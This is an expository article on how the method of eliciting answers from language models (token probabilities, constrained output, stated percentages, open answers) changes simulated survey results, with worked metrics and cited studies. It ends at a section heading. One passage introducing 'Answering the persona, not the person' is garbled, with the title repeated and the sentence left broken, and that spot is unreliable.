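# How the way an answer is elicited changes what language models say to survey questions

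## What it means to put a survey question to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Some researchers put survey questions to such models to learn which opinions they give people who consult them about politics, religion or money. Others use the models as a substitute for human respondents, since a survey that takes months and thousands of dollars in the field takes minutes on a computer. This second use largely began with Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the social backgrounds of Americans and compared its answers with those of the matching groups. They called the result a "silicon sample". For some questions and some groups, the model's answers came close to the human ones, according to the literature review in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*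 (2026).

For both purposes, researchers need one answer from the short list a closed survey question offers, but a language model produces probabilities and running text. The elicitation method is the procedure that turns this output into a survey answer. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) produced 32 million simulated answers with eight elicitation methods and found significant differences in how well the answers matched those of real people.

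### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

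There are two basic ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, so the same prompt gives the same reply every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would follow in about a third of the runs. A setting called temperature adjusts the odds before the draw. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ the temperature, then

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

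A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which makes sampling nearly greedy. A temperature of 10 flattens the four probabilities to between 0.23 and 0.27.

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A survey asks how confident people are that their town's tap water is safe to drink, and offers four answers: A, very confident; B, somewhat confident; C, not very confident; D, not at all confident. Of the people who reply, 45 per cent choose A, 30 per cent B, 15 per cent C and 10 per cent D.

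If a model's probabilities for the four letters exactly matched these human shares, sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce the shares over many runs. At temperature 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100 per cent, the same model would give 62, 28, 7 and 3 per cent. Greedy decoding would give A every time, so a reader who saw only the output would conclude that everyone trusts the water.

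In practice, answers often change less than this. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) simulated thousands of European respondents at a temperature of 0.5, then repeated the exercise at 0.2 and 1.0 with three of their four models and saw only limited differences. Small differences are expected when a model already puts almost all its probability on one option, because changing the temperature then has little effect on which option is sampled. The temperature is still worth reporting in any study that samples answers.

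### Base models, post-trained models and persona prompts

Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training a language model. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. The second is instruction tuning, in which the model is trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses. The third is preference alignment, in which the model is trained on pairs of replies, one marked as better, usually by people, and learns to produce the better kind. A model that has gone through the later stages is called a post-trained model, and nearly every chatbot the public uses is one.

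Base models and post-trained models need different prompts. A base model continues the text it is given, so the researcher has to write a document that would naturally continue with a survey answer. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used an interview transcript that stops where the participant's reply would begin. A post-trained model follows instructions, so they told it to simulate a survey participant and return only that participant's answer.

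A persona prompt adds a description of the person or group whose answer the model is to give. In the transcript version, Grief-Albert and colleagues inserted an earlier exchange in which the participant states a political affiliation; in the instruction version, they named the attribute directly. Other personas are more detailed. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues built each one from a real respondent's record in the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, including country, age, education, occupation, money troubles, internet use, political interest and trust in institutions. Ahnert and colleagues also supplied individual profiles, but they told the model it was a political scientist predicting the response, so it was forecasting a person's answer without role-playing that person.

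A prompt without a persona can still steer the model's answers. In their condition without a persona, Grief-Albert and colleagues asked post-trained models for responses reflecting the full range of American opinion. A study that reports answers "without a persona" may therefore have asked for something quite different from the model's own view, and readers can tell only from the exact prompt.

### Closed and open questions

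Survey designers distinguish closed questions, where respondents choose from a list, from open ones, where they reply in their own words. The format affects people's answers too. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 American presidential election that asked which one issue had mattered most to people's vote. When respondents were offered a list of five issues, 58 per cent chose the economy and 8 per cent gave an answer that was not on the list. Without the list, 35 per cent named the economy and 43 per cent gave an answer that was not among the five.

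The order of the options also affects people's answers. In telephone surveys they tend to pick items they heard late in the list, and on paper or screen, items near the top. Pew Research Center randomises the order of many lists for this reason. With ordered scales, such as the one in the tap-water question, it can only reverse the order for some respondents, because shuffling "very" and "not at all" would confuse respondents. Both methods spread the effect across the sample but don't remove it.

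People answer open and closed questions differently, so a model that does the same is not by itself at fault. The human figures used as the standard also depend on the format of the survey that produced them. If 45 per cent of people chose answer A after reading four options on a screen, a model that answers without seeing those options has been asked a different question.

### Three things a researcher may want

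The first possible aim is to learn the model's own answer. Human surveys can't show whether that answer is right or wrong, but researchers can check whether the model gives the same opinion when the options are reordered or when a user raises the subject in ordinary conversation. Ahnert and colleagues distinguish this aim from their own, which was to simulate people, and they leave open whether their ranking of methods would hold for studies of the model itself.

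A second target is the answer of a particular person, for instance to fill in a question that they skipped. The model's answers can be checked against real ones, at least for people who did answer. The third target is the percentage of adults, or of some group of adults, who would choose each option. A researcher can estimate these percentages by simulating many individuals and counting their answers, or by asking the model for the percentages directly. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that which method works better depends partly on the kind of model.

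An elicitation method that suits one target can fail for another. Percentages are an odd reply to the first request, though natural for the third, because a model that writes "45 per cent very confident" has predicted how people would answer without expressing a view on the water. Hou and Wang (2026) also point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that a set of predicted shares becomes a file of simulated people only after somebody adds a rule for drawing answers from it.

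One might hope that the second and third targets at least go together, so that a model good at individuals would be good at shares. They come apart, in both directions. *Answering the persona, not the person*, a paper from 2026, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026)

One study compares simulated answers with the matched individual's answer and with the estimated average answer of people with the same characteristics. The correlations with individuals' answers were low, at 0.28 for Google's Gemini and 0.26 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The correlations with the averages were higher, at 0.59 and 0.55. Real people's answers correlated with those same averages at only 0.44, so the simulated respondents were more typical of their groups than the groups' actual members.

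On an index of general attitudes to AI, running from 1 to 4, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individual respondents, with a mean squared error of 0.292 against 0.364 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. But the standard deviation of Claude's answers was only 54 per cent of that of the human answers, compared with 85 per cent for GPT's. Claude would therefore be the better choice for filling in missing answers, but GPT would give a more realistic range of opinion.

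The reason is partly mathematical. People who share a profile still disagree with one another, and the total variance of their answers splits accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

Here $Y$ is the answer and $X$ the profile. The first term is variation between profiles, and the second is variation among people with the same profile. A method that minimises squared error on individuals predicts the average for each profile, which drops the second term. Conventional statistical models do this too. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues trained several such models on the real answers, and these had lower individual error than every language model but showed only about half the human spread. A narrow range of simulated answers therefore misrepresents the population, but it does not prove that the language model has misunderstood anybody.

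A simulation can also match the overall share of people who hold a view while getting the shares within groups wrong. Hou and Wang give the example of two groups of equal size in which 30 and 70 per cent of people hold some view. A simulation that puts both groups at 50 per cent gets the population share exactly right but misses the 40-point difference between the groups.

### Four kinds of elicitation method

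On the tap-water question, the four kinds work as follows.

To use token probabilities, the researcher shows the model the question and the labelled options, then reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. The researcher rescales these four numbers to sum to one and uses them as the shares for the four options, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

With constrained output, the model must reply with only one of the four options, because of an instruction in the prompt, software that blocks all other tokens, or both. Each run yields a single answer, such as B, and researchers calculate each option's share by counting answers over many runs or many personas.

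With a verbalised distribution, the model writes a percentage for every option, for example 50, 30, 15 and 5. The researcher uses these numbers as the shares, without sampling answers and counting them.

With open-ended classification, the model answers in its own words, for example that the water is mostly fine but tastes odd in summer. A person or a language model then assigns that answer to one of the four options, here presumably B.

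Published studies group the methods differently. Ahnert and colleagues and *QSTN* (2025), which describes a software toolkit, count verbalised distributions as restricted generation because the model still has to fill in a fixed format. When a study concludes that "restricted" methods did best, it is worth checking whether the best results came from single answers or percentages.

### Scoring the answers

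For individuals the simplest score is accuracy, the fraction of people whose actual answer the method reproduces. If $y_i$ is the answer of person $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the simulated one and $N$ the number of people,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Accuracy rewards a method for ignoring rare answers. Macro F1, the main individual score in the work of Ahnert and colleagues, corrects for this by treating every option as equally important. For each option $k$ it combines precision $P_k$ (of the people to whom the method gave answer $k$, the fraction who really chose it) with recall $R_k$ (of the people who really chose $k$, the fraction the method found), and then averages over the $K$ options:

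$$\text{Macro F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}$$

For shares, the usual score is total variation distance. With $H(k)$ the human share of option $k$ and $M(k)$ the simulated one,

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|H(k)-M(k)|$$

The distance between two sets of answer shares runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. It equals the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two to match. Suppose 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent of people choose A, B, C and D. A method that answers A for everyone differs from these shares by 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. These differences sum to 1.10, and the distance is half that, 0.55. Equal shares of 25 per cent differ from the human shares by 0.20, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so their distance is 0.25. The first method identifies the most common answer, but its distance is more than twice that of equal shares,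 which contain no information about how people answered.

Total variation distance treats all mistakes alike, so moving a person from A to B costs as much as moving that person from A to D. On an ordered scale this is too crude, and many studies use the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move on average. Grief-Albert and colleagues compute it from the running totals of the two sets of shares:

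$$W_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(H(j)-M(j)\big)\right|$$

The human running totals are 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90. If everyone answers A, the simulated totals are 1, 1 and 1, and the distance is 0.55 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.90 steps. If the answers are split equally among the options, the distance is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.60 steps. A method can do better than another on one distance and worse on the other. If everyone answers B, the total variation distance is 0.70, which is worse than when everyone answers A, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.80, which is better, because B is nearer the middle of opinion. With four options, this form of the Wasserstein distance can reach 3, so its values can't be compared directly with total variation distances or with results from scales of another length.

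The output of many methods has to be converted before it can be scored. Ahnert and colleagues turned each single answer into a distribution with all its weight on that answer, then averaged over the people in a group to get shares. Where a method gave a whole distribution for each person, they kept only the most likely option for the individual score. This loses information, because a person for whom the method gives A 45 per cent counts the same as one for whom it gives A 99 per cent. Scoring rules that use the whole distribution avoid the loss. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) uses such a rule and treats the model's probabilities as a forecast of each person's answer.

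### Baselines that a result should beat

None of these scores means much alone, so the table also gives them for three procedures that answer the tap-water question without a language model. If a procedure involves chance, its figures are what a large sample would give.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer: A for everyone | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
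| Equal shares: each option at random | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Human answers, randomly shuffled | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Always picking the most common answer gives the best accuracy but does worse on every other measure. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore favour a method whose answers, added up, don't match any real population. Shuffling gives each person someone else's real answer, which keeps the share of each answer exactly right but removes the link to individuals. Shuffled answers are therefore a useful minimum standard for individual scores, but not for shares.

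How hard a baseline is to beat depends on the questions. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024), equal shares scored a total variation distance of 0.36 and the majority answer about 0.71. On the economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, equal shares scored 0.27. A model with a distance of 0.30 would do better than equal shares on the first set and worse on the second.

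Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared language models' predictions for individuals with a tougher baseline, a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. They built the table from half of their human data and tested it on respondents from the other half. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the table was right for 58.9 per cent of people, and none of the four language models did better. On questions about values from 63 countries, the table scored 38.8 per cent, while the models scored between 17 and 25 per cent when asked for a single answer.

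In the same experiment, two methods had almost the same accuracy but differed widely in how well they reproduced the shares. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 58.7 per cent on the American questions when Chen and colleagues asked it for one answer per person, and 58.3 per cent when they asked for a probability for each option and kept the most likely. But asking for probabilities reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the gap between two distributions that is 0 when they match, from 0.090 to 0.011.

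A lookup table needs human data, and someone simulating a survey may have none for the question being asked. Giving each answer option an equal share needs no data, so any simulation of a population should at least beat that baseline. Where older or partial human answers exist, the fair test is whether the model adds anything to them.

People do not answer surveys consistently themselves, which limits how accurately a model can be expected to predict their answers. Hou and Wang report a study of 1,052 American adults by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which simulated answers to General Social Survey questions were right 60.4 per cent of the time with demographic personas, and 72.8 per cent with interviews and earlier survey answers added. When the same people took the survey again, they matched their own first answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The added information therefore closed about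 two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the demographic personas and people's consistency with themselves.

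## Reading the answer from token probabilities

Researchers who take a survey answer from token probabilities usually use the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its reply. They call these first-token probabilities.

### From the prompt to the shares

For the tap-water question, the prompt contains the question, the four lettered options, and a closing line such as "Answer:". It ends where the letter should come next. The researcher runs the model once and looks up the probabilities of the tokens that could follow. Software usually returns these as logarithms, so the researcher has to exponentiate them.

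One letter can correspond to several tokens. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "A", "A" with a space before it and lower-case "a", and a model may spread its probability over all of them. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) had models complete sentences about drawing coloured marbles from a bag. For each colour word, they added up the probabilities of the versions with and without a capital and a leading space. Where the options have no letters, the same step adds up the probabilities of different ways to start an option's text. In a question about the 2016 American election, Ahnert and colleagues counted "Don", "donald" and "Tru" towards Donald Trump.

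The researcher then drops all other tokens and rescales what is left so that it sums to one. If $V_k$ is the set of tokens that stand for option $k$, and $P(v \mid x)$ is the probability of token $v$ after the prompt $x$, the simulated share of option $k$ is

$$M(k) = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_k} P(v \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{v \in V_j} P(v \mid x)}$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.56, B 0.10, and C and D 0.02 each. The remaining 0.30 goes to tokens such as "Sure" that would begin a longer reply. Dividing each option's probability by their total of 0.70 gives shares of 80, 14, 3 and 3 per cent. The total variation distance between these and the human shares of 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent is 0.35. It would be 0.25 if every option had an equal share.

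Leaving out a variant changes the result. If the 0.56 for A is made up of 0.41 for the plain letter and 0.15 for the letter with a space before it, a script that misses the second version reports 75 per cent for A instead of 80.

To simulate a population, the researcher repeats the procedure with one persona prompt per respondent and averages the shares.

### How the method entered survey research

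The early work used GPT-3, a base model. In *Out of One, Many*, the preprint of the silicon-sample study, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a description of a person should shift the probabilities of political answers, just as any other preceding text shifts what comes next. Before each task, they put a short first-person backstory based on a real survey respondent, with details such as ideology, party, race, gender and age.

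Nobody knows exactly what mix of people a model's training text represents, and it is unlikely to match the electorate. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. With $V$ for the vote and $B$ for the backstory, the simulated vote share is

$$P(V) = \sum_{B} P_{\text{model}}(V \mid B)\,P_{\text{survey}}(B)$$

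This corrects the composition of the sample but not errors in $P_{\text{model}}(V \mid B)$, the model's prediction for a given kind of person.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, applied the letter procedure on a much larger scale. They read nine models' letter probabilities on 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls and compared them with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Their score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance as a fraction of its maximum, so a perfect match scores 1. Against political moderates, for example, a small base model named ada scored 0.82, while text-davinci-003, a post-trained model about 500 times its size, scored 0.71. The larger model put more than 99 per cent of its probability on approval of Joe Biden. A model that spreads its probability widely can score fairly well without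 tracking opinion at all, so ada's higher score may come more from that spread than from accuracy.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 questions from two cross-national surveys to a post-trained Anthropic model. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41.2 per cent of respondents in the United States and 83.1 per cent in Russia chose it.

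Another question was about sex between unmarried adults. With no country in the prompt, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would answer, this rose to 73.9 per cent, although only about 31 per cent of Russian respondents had chosen that answer. A single written answer would have shown that the model's reply had changed, but not how far its probability exceeded the Russian share.

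### What rescaling hides

The shares of 80, 14, 3 and 3 per cent don't show that the researcher discarded a probability of 0.30. A model that gave the four letters probabilities of 0.0056, 0.0010, 0.0002 and 0.0002, and so would almost certainly begin with something else, would produce the same shares.

Rescaling means assuming, for no particular reason, that replies beginning with "Sure" would split among the options exactly as the other replies do. If all of them chose A, the model's written answers would be 86 per cent A, and the distance from the human shares would be 0.41. If all of them chose B, the shares would be 56, 40, 2 and 2 per cent, and the distance would be 0.21, which is smaller than the distance for equal shares. The most favourable split would reduce it to 0.11. The same token probabilities could therefore come from a fairly good simulation or a very poor one.

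The simplest safeguard is to report the total probability on the valid options before rescaling, which is 0.70 in this example. Lovering and colleagues call this total the probability mass. They consider a mass of around 0.30 too low to show that the model has understood the task, and start interpreting the split between options once the mass exceeds roughly 0.75. In their sentences about marbles, the mass on the two colours was between 0.30 and 0.54 for the eight base models. For post-trained versions of the same models, it was between 0.54 and 1.00, and mostly above 0.75.

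Santurkar and colleagues ran the same check on their survey questions and found that the models put at least 30 per cent of their probability on the answer letters on average, which they considered reasonable. By the stricter standard, this is borderline. The models that did poorly on this check were mostly base models, the kind that came closest to public opinion in their results.

A model can put most of its probability on the listed answers and still divide it wrongly among them. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was told that a bag held 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, it gave red a probability of 99.7 per cent.

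Many surveys record a "refused" category, which has no place on a scale from "very confident" to "not at all confident". Santurkar and colleagues therefore left it out of the shares and calculated a separate refusal rate from its probability relative to all the options. The refusal rate was 1.5 per cent for people, between 13 and 21 per cent for the four base models, and 2 per cent for text-davinci-003. If they had dropped the refusal option without reporting it, their results would have left out up to about a fifth of the base models' probability on the listed answers.

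### Variants and what they repair

The most direct remedy for openings such as "Sure" is to start the model's reply with a fixed phrase and read the probabilities after it. Ahnert and colleagues used "My answer is". Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, used "Certainly! I would select option" as one of three prompt styles. After such a phrase, an option letter is almost the only natural continuation, so the total probability on the options should rise towards 1. But the model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including the prefix. The shares therefore describe replies that begin with those words, which may differ from the replies the model would have given without them. A researcher can get some idea of the difference by trying two or three prefixes.

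Restricting the vocabulary looks like a stronger remedy for the same problem, but it isn't one. Software blocks every token except the option labels, so the model can't begin with "Sure". Blocking a token removes its score from the softmax and leaves the other scores alone. If $u_k$ is the score of label $k$ and $\mathcal{L}$ the set of labels, the restricted probability is

$$\frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{L}} e^{u_j}} = \frac{P(k)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{L}} P(j)}$$

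The right-hand side is the ordinary rescaled share, so at temperature 1, and with the same tokens counted, restriction gives 80, 14, 3 and 3 per cent again. It does solve the problem of missing data. Ahnert and colleagues added this variant because many services return only the most likely tokens, and a rare option may not be among them. But restriction forces the total probability of the labels to be 1, so the researcher needs an unrestricted run to see what it was before.

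Neither variant helps when the options have no labels and begin alike. Without letters, "not very confident" and "not at all confident" both start with "not", and the first token can't separate them. The researcher can then score the whole text of each option. If option $k$ consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_{n_k}$, its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_k = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n_k} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)^{-1/n_k}$$

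Low perplexity means that the model finds the text likely. Shen and colleagues turn perplexities into shares by inverting and rescaling them:

$$M(k) = \frac{1/\mathrm{PPL}_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} 1/\mathrm{PPL}_j}$$

When every answer option is one token long, scoring the options is the same as the first-token method. Scoring also works with models that do not follow instructions, because the researcher supplies the answers and the model only assigns them probabilities.

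The exponent $1/n_k$ keeps long options from scoring lower merely because they have more tokens to multiply, but it also means the shares no longer reflect how often the model would write each option. Suppose the two tokens of "very confident" have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.90, and the four tokens of "not at all confident" have 0.05, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.98. The products are 0.18 and 0.028, so the model is more than six times as likely to write the first phrase as the second. Yet the inverse perplexities are 0.42 and 0.41, which makes the two options look almost equally popular. The later words of a long option are easy to predict once it has begun, and they raise its average. Nearly equal shares from this method may therefore come from the wording of the options, and a study that uses it should state how it adjusted for length.

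Temperature scaling addresses a different complaint, that the shares are too concentrated. The researcher raises each share to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales. With $\tau = 2$, the shares in the example become 56, 23, 10 and 10 per cent, and the distance from the human shares drops from 0.35 to 0.11. This improvement is less impressive because the human shares were known when $\tau$ was chosen. For a new question, the researcher would have to take $\tau$ from other questions with human data and hope that it carries over. Scaling also can't change the ranking of the options or break a tie, so C and D stay equal at any temperature.

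Santurkar and colleagues used the same operation in reverse, applying a temperature of 0.001 to the human shares so that the most popular answer gets 100 per cent. They then compared the models with these adjusted shares, which can show whether a model with concentrated probabilities at least concentrates them on the majority view.

### When the interface withholds the numbers

This method requires access to the token probabilities. Researchers can see all of them for a model that anyone can download, but for a commercial model, the company decides what to show. According to Santurkar and colleagues, in early 2023 OpenAI returned probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens, and AI21 Labs returned them for 10. Ahnert and colleagues give OpenAI's limit as 20.

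A list of the twenty most probable tokens can omit some of the four answer letters, because variants of a popular letter and openings such as "Sure", "I" and "As" can take up several places. Unpopular options are the most likely to be missing. Treating their probability as zero understates minority opinion, and for a rare view this error can account for the entire result.

Santurkar and colleagues calculated an upper bound for answer options missing from the list of returned tokens. A missing option can't be more likely than the least likely token on the list, or exceed the probability left over after adding up the listed tokens. If the returned tokens add up to 0.97 and the least likely has a probability of 0.002, a missing D can have at most 0.002, and they assign it that value. When the smallest returned probability is tiny, the missing option's probability must be tiny too. Otherwise,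 the researcher can report the shares with the missing option at zero and at its bound.

Providers can also withdraw access to token probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, report that OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. After that, a study that depended on those probabilities could not have been repeated with that model. If an interface returns no probabilities, the only way to estimate them is to have the model answer many times and count how often it gives each answer.

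### The case for token probabilities

Token probabilities give the model's share for each answer in one run, while estimating it by counting sampled answers takes many. In the running example, the model's rescaled share for A is 80 per cent. If a researcher sampled 100 one-letter answers instead, the count for A would vary by chance, usually falling between about 72 and 88. Estimating the share to within one percentage point would take around 6,000 answers.

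Sampling is most likely to miss rare answers. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a probability of 10 per cent has an 81 per cent chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7, a common setup. This is partly because, with two options, that temperature lowers the 10 per cent probability to about 4 per cent.

The method also suits base models, because they are trained to produce these probabilities. A base model may not follow an instruction to state percentages or answer with one letter, but it always assigns a probability to each possible answer.

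Hu and Levy argue that a model's probabilities show which text it treats as likely, while a question about that text also tests the model's ability to report on it. They compared the two methods on tasks with right answers. In one experiment, they measured whether a model gave "arrow" or "interview" a higher probability after "The archer released the". In the prompted version, they asked the model which word was more likely to come next. Other experiments covered the last word of a sentence and choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

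Across six models, measuring token probabilities directly nearly always worked as well as prompting or better. The results of the two methods agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They tested GPT-3 and Flan-T5 models but no chat models, and their prompts included no worked examples, so the size of the gap may well be different now.

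Hu and Levy's results favour natural continuations over questions about labelled options. They are not evidence for token probabilities as such, because Hu and Levy read token probabilities in the prompted versions too. For the grammar questions, they labelled the sentences 1 and 2, asked which was better, and compared the probabilities of the two digits. A survey question with options A to D has the same form. The counterpart of their direct method would be to compare the probability of "I am very confident that our tap water is safe" with that of the same sentence with "not at all" in place of "very", or to use an interview transcript that breaks off before the reply.

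The strongest evidence on efficiency comes from a marketing study. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. They held the price of Huggies at 30 cents and varied that of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps, with 1,000 runs at each of the 16 prices. The model could phrase its reply freely, so the brand might follow "I would choose" or a longer preamble. In each run, Sun and Zhang found the first token that settled the choice, which they call the pivot token, then read the probabilities of the alternatives at that point and rescaled them. This method works even when the reply opens with a word such as "Sure", without forcing the model to skip it.

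They prove that at temperature 1 these probabilities, averaged over many runs, converge on the same shares as the model's actual choices, even though the pivot token falls in a different place each time. They also prove that the probabilities get there with less noise. If $b$ is the rescaled probability of an option at the pivot token, and $c$ is 1 when the model chooses that option and 0 otherwise, then

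$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \mathrm{Var}(b) + E[b(1-b)]$$

The last term comes from the randomness of the final draw, and reading the probability removes it. If the letter always comes first, the text before it never changes, so $b$ is the same in every run and $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ is zero. The basic procedure therefore needs only one run.

In the nappy experiment, the variance averaged over the prices was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for probabilities. Sun and Zhang needed 5 runs per price with probabilities and 93 with choices to estimate the effect of price on choice to within 10 per cent of its true value, with 95 per cent confidence. To get within 5 per cent, they needed 16 runs per price with probabilities and 383 with choices. When they repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, using probabilities reduced the number of runs by a smaller factor, about six.

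The "true value" in these comparisons is the model's own behaviour over 1,000 runs, and no shoppers took part. Sun and Zhang say explicitly that they are studying how to measure the model, regardless of how closely it resembles people. If the model chooses A 80 per cent of the time and people choose it 45 per cent of the time, a more efficient estimate of the model's share is still 35 points above the human share. Ahnert and colleagues did use human answers in their tests, and methods based on token probabilities often did worse than the alternatives.

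In a side experiment, Sun and Zhang required a one-word answer, so the model had to name the brand first. Its choices then changed more abruptly with price than they had in free replies. The usual survey prompt imposes the same constraint, so it can change the distribution it is meant to measure.

In the other, they asked the model to state the probability that it would buy each brand. It put Pampers between 42 and 49 per cent at every price. When it actually chose, it picked Pampers almost always below 30 cents and about half the time at 34 cents. Stated percentages are therefore no substitute for token probabilities for learning what the model would choose, but they can come closer to people's answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a post-trained model gave the same answer in all 200 repeated calls, yet it correctly described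 the distribution it was meant to draw from as 70 to 30.

The saving disappears when the model has settled on an answer before the token at which the researcher reads the probabilities. This can happen routinely with reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before replying. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the probability of B at the next token is close to 1, the term $b(1-b)$ is close to zero, and the run yields no more information than a single sampled answer. The uncertainty is then in the reasoning, and the researcher has to rerun all of the reasoning many times to measure that uncertainty. Sun and Zhang add that some services return only the final answer, and that the pivot token is hard to identify when a model weighs several options along the way.

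## When the first token is not the model's answer

Rescaling the letter probabilities does not distort the results if replies that begin with something other than an option letter would have split among the options in the same way. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, let models finish their replies and found that the letter with the highest first-token probability was often not the answer the model gave.

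### Preambles, refusals and favoured labels

Post-trained models often start with a polite phrase. When Wang and colleagues asked how American universities compare with those of other developed countries, one model began with "Sure!" and gave its answer, "C. Above average", only at the end of the sentence. Every letter was an unlikely first token, and the most likely letter at that position may not be the one the model later writes.

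Such openings can be almost automatic. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. When forced to start with much less likely tokens, the model solved about as many problems, so the opening was a matter of style and had little to do with the answer.

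Refusals are a worse problem, because rescaling turns them into opinions. In Wang and colleagues' study, a model asked about confidence in the French president picked the listed option "Refused", while a model asked about the European Union wrote that it had no personal opinions and named no option. Adding up the probability of the "Refused" label misses the second reply, because it begins with "I". Santurkar and colleagues calculated their refusal rates from the label alone, so the 2 per cent they found for text-davinci-003 may be too low.

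Some procedures make refusals even harder to detect. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) records equal shares for all the options when none of the 20 most likely first tokens is a usable answer letter. In the tap-water example, equal shares are closer to the human answers than 80, 14, 3 and 3 per cent are, so a model could score better by refusing.

The third problem is that a model can give a label extra probability whatever answer it stands for. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, much of it from Chujie Zheng and colleagues. On 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6 per cent of the time and D 15.8 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C, choosing it 32.3 per cent of the time. Removing the letters and using the text of the options cut a measure of this bias from 5.5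 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5, which suggests that the letter matters more than the position. For Falcon-7B-Instruct the measure fell from 28.7 to 13.7, so almost half of the bias had some other source.

A model can also lose the link between labels and options altogether. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, trained copies of a small Qwen3 model on web pages that individual people had visited. Afterwards, answers read from the letter probabilities were no better than chance on four-option control questions. Scoring the text of the options instead gave the right answer 70 to 72 per cent of the time, so the models still had the knowledge.

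### How often the first token and the written answer disagree

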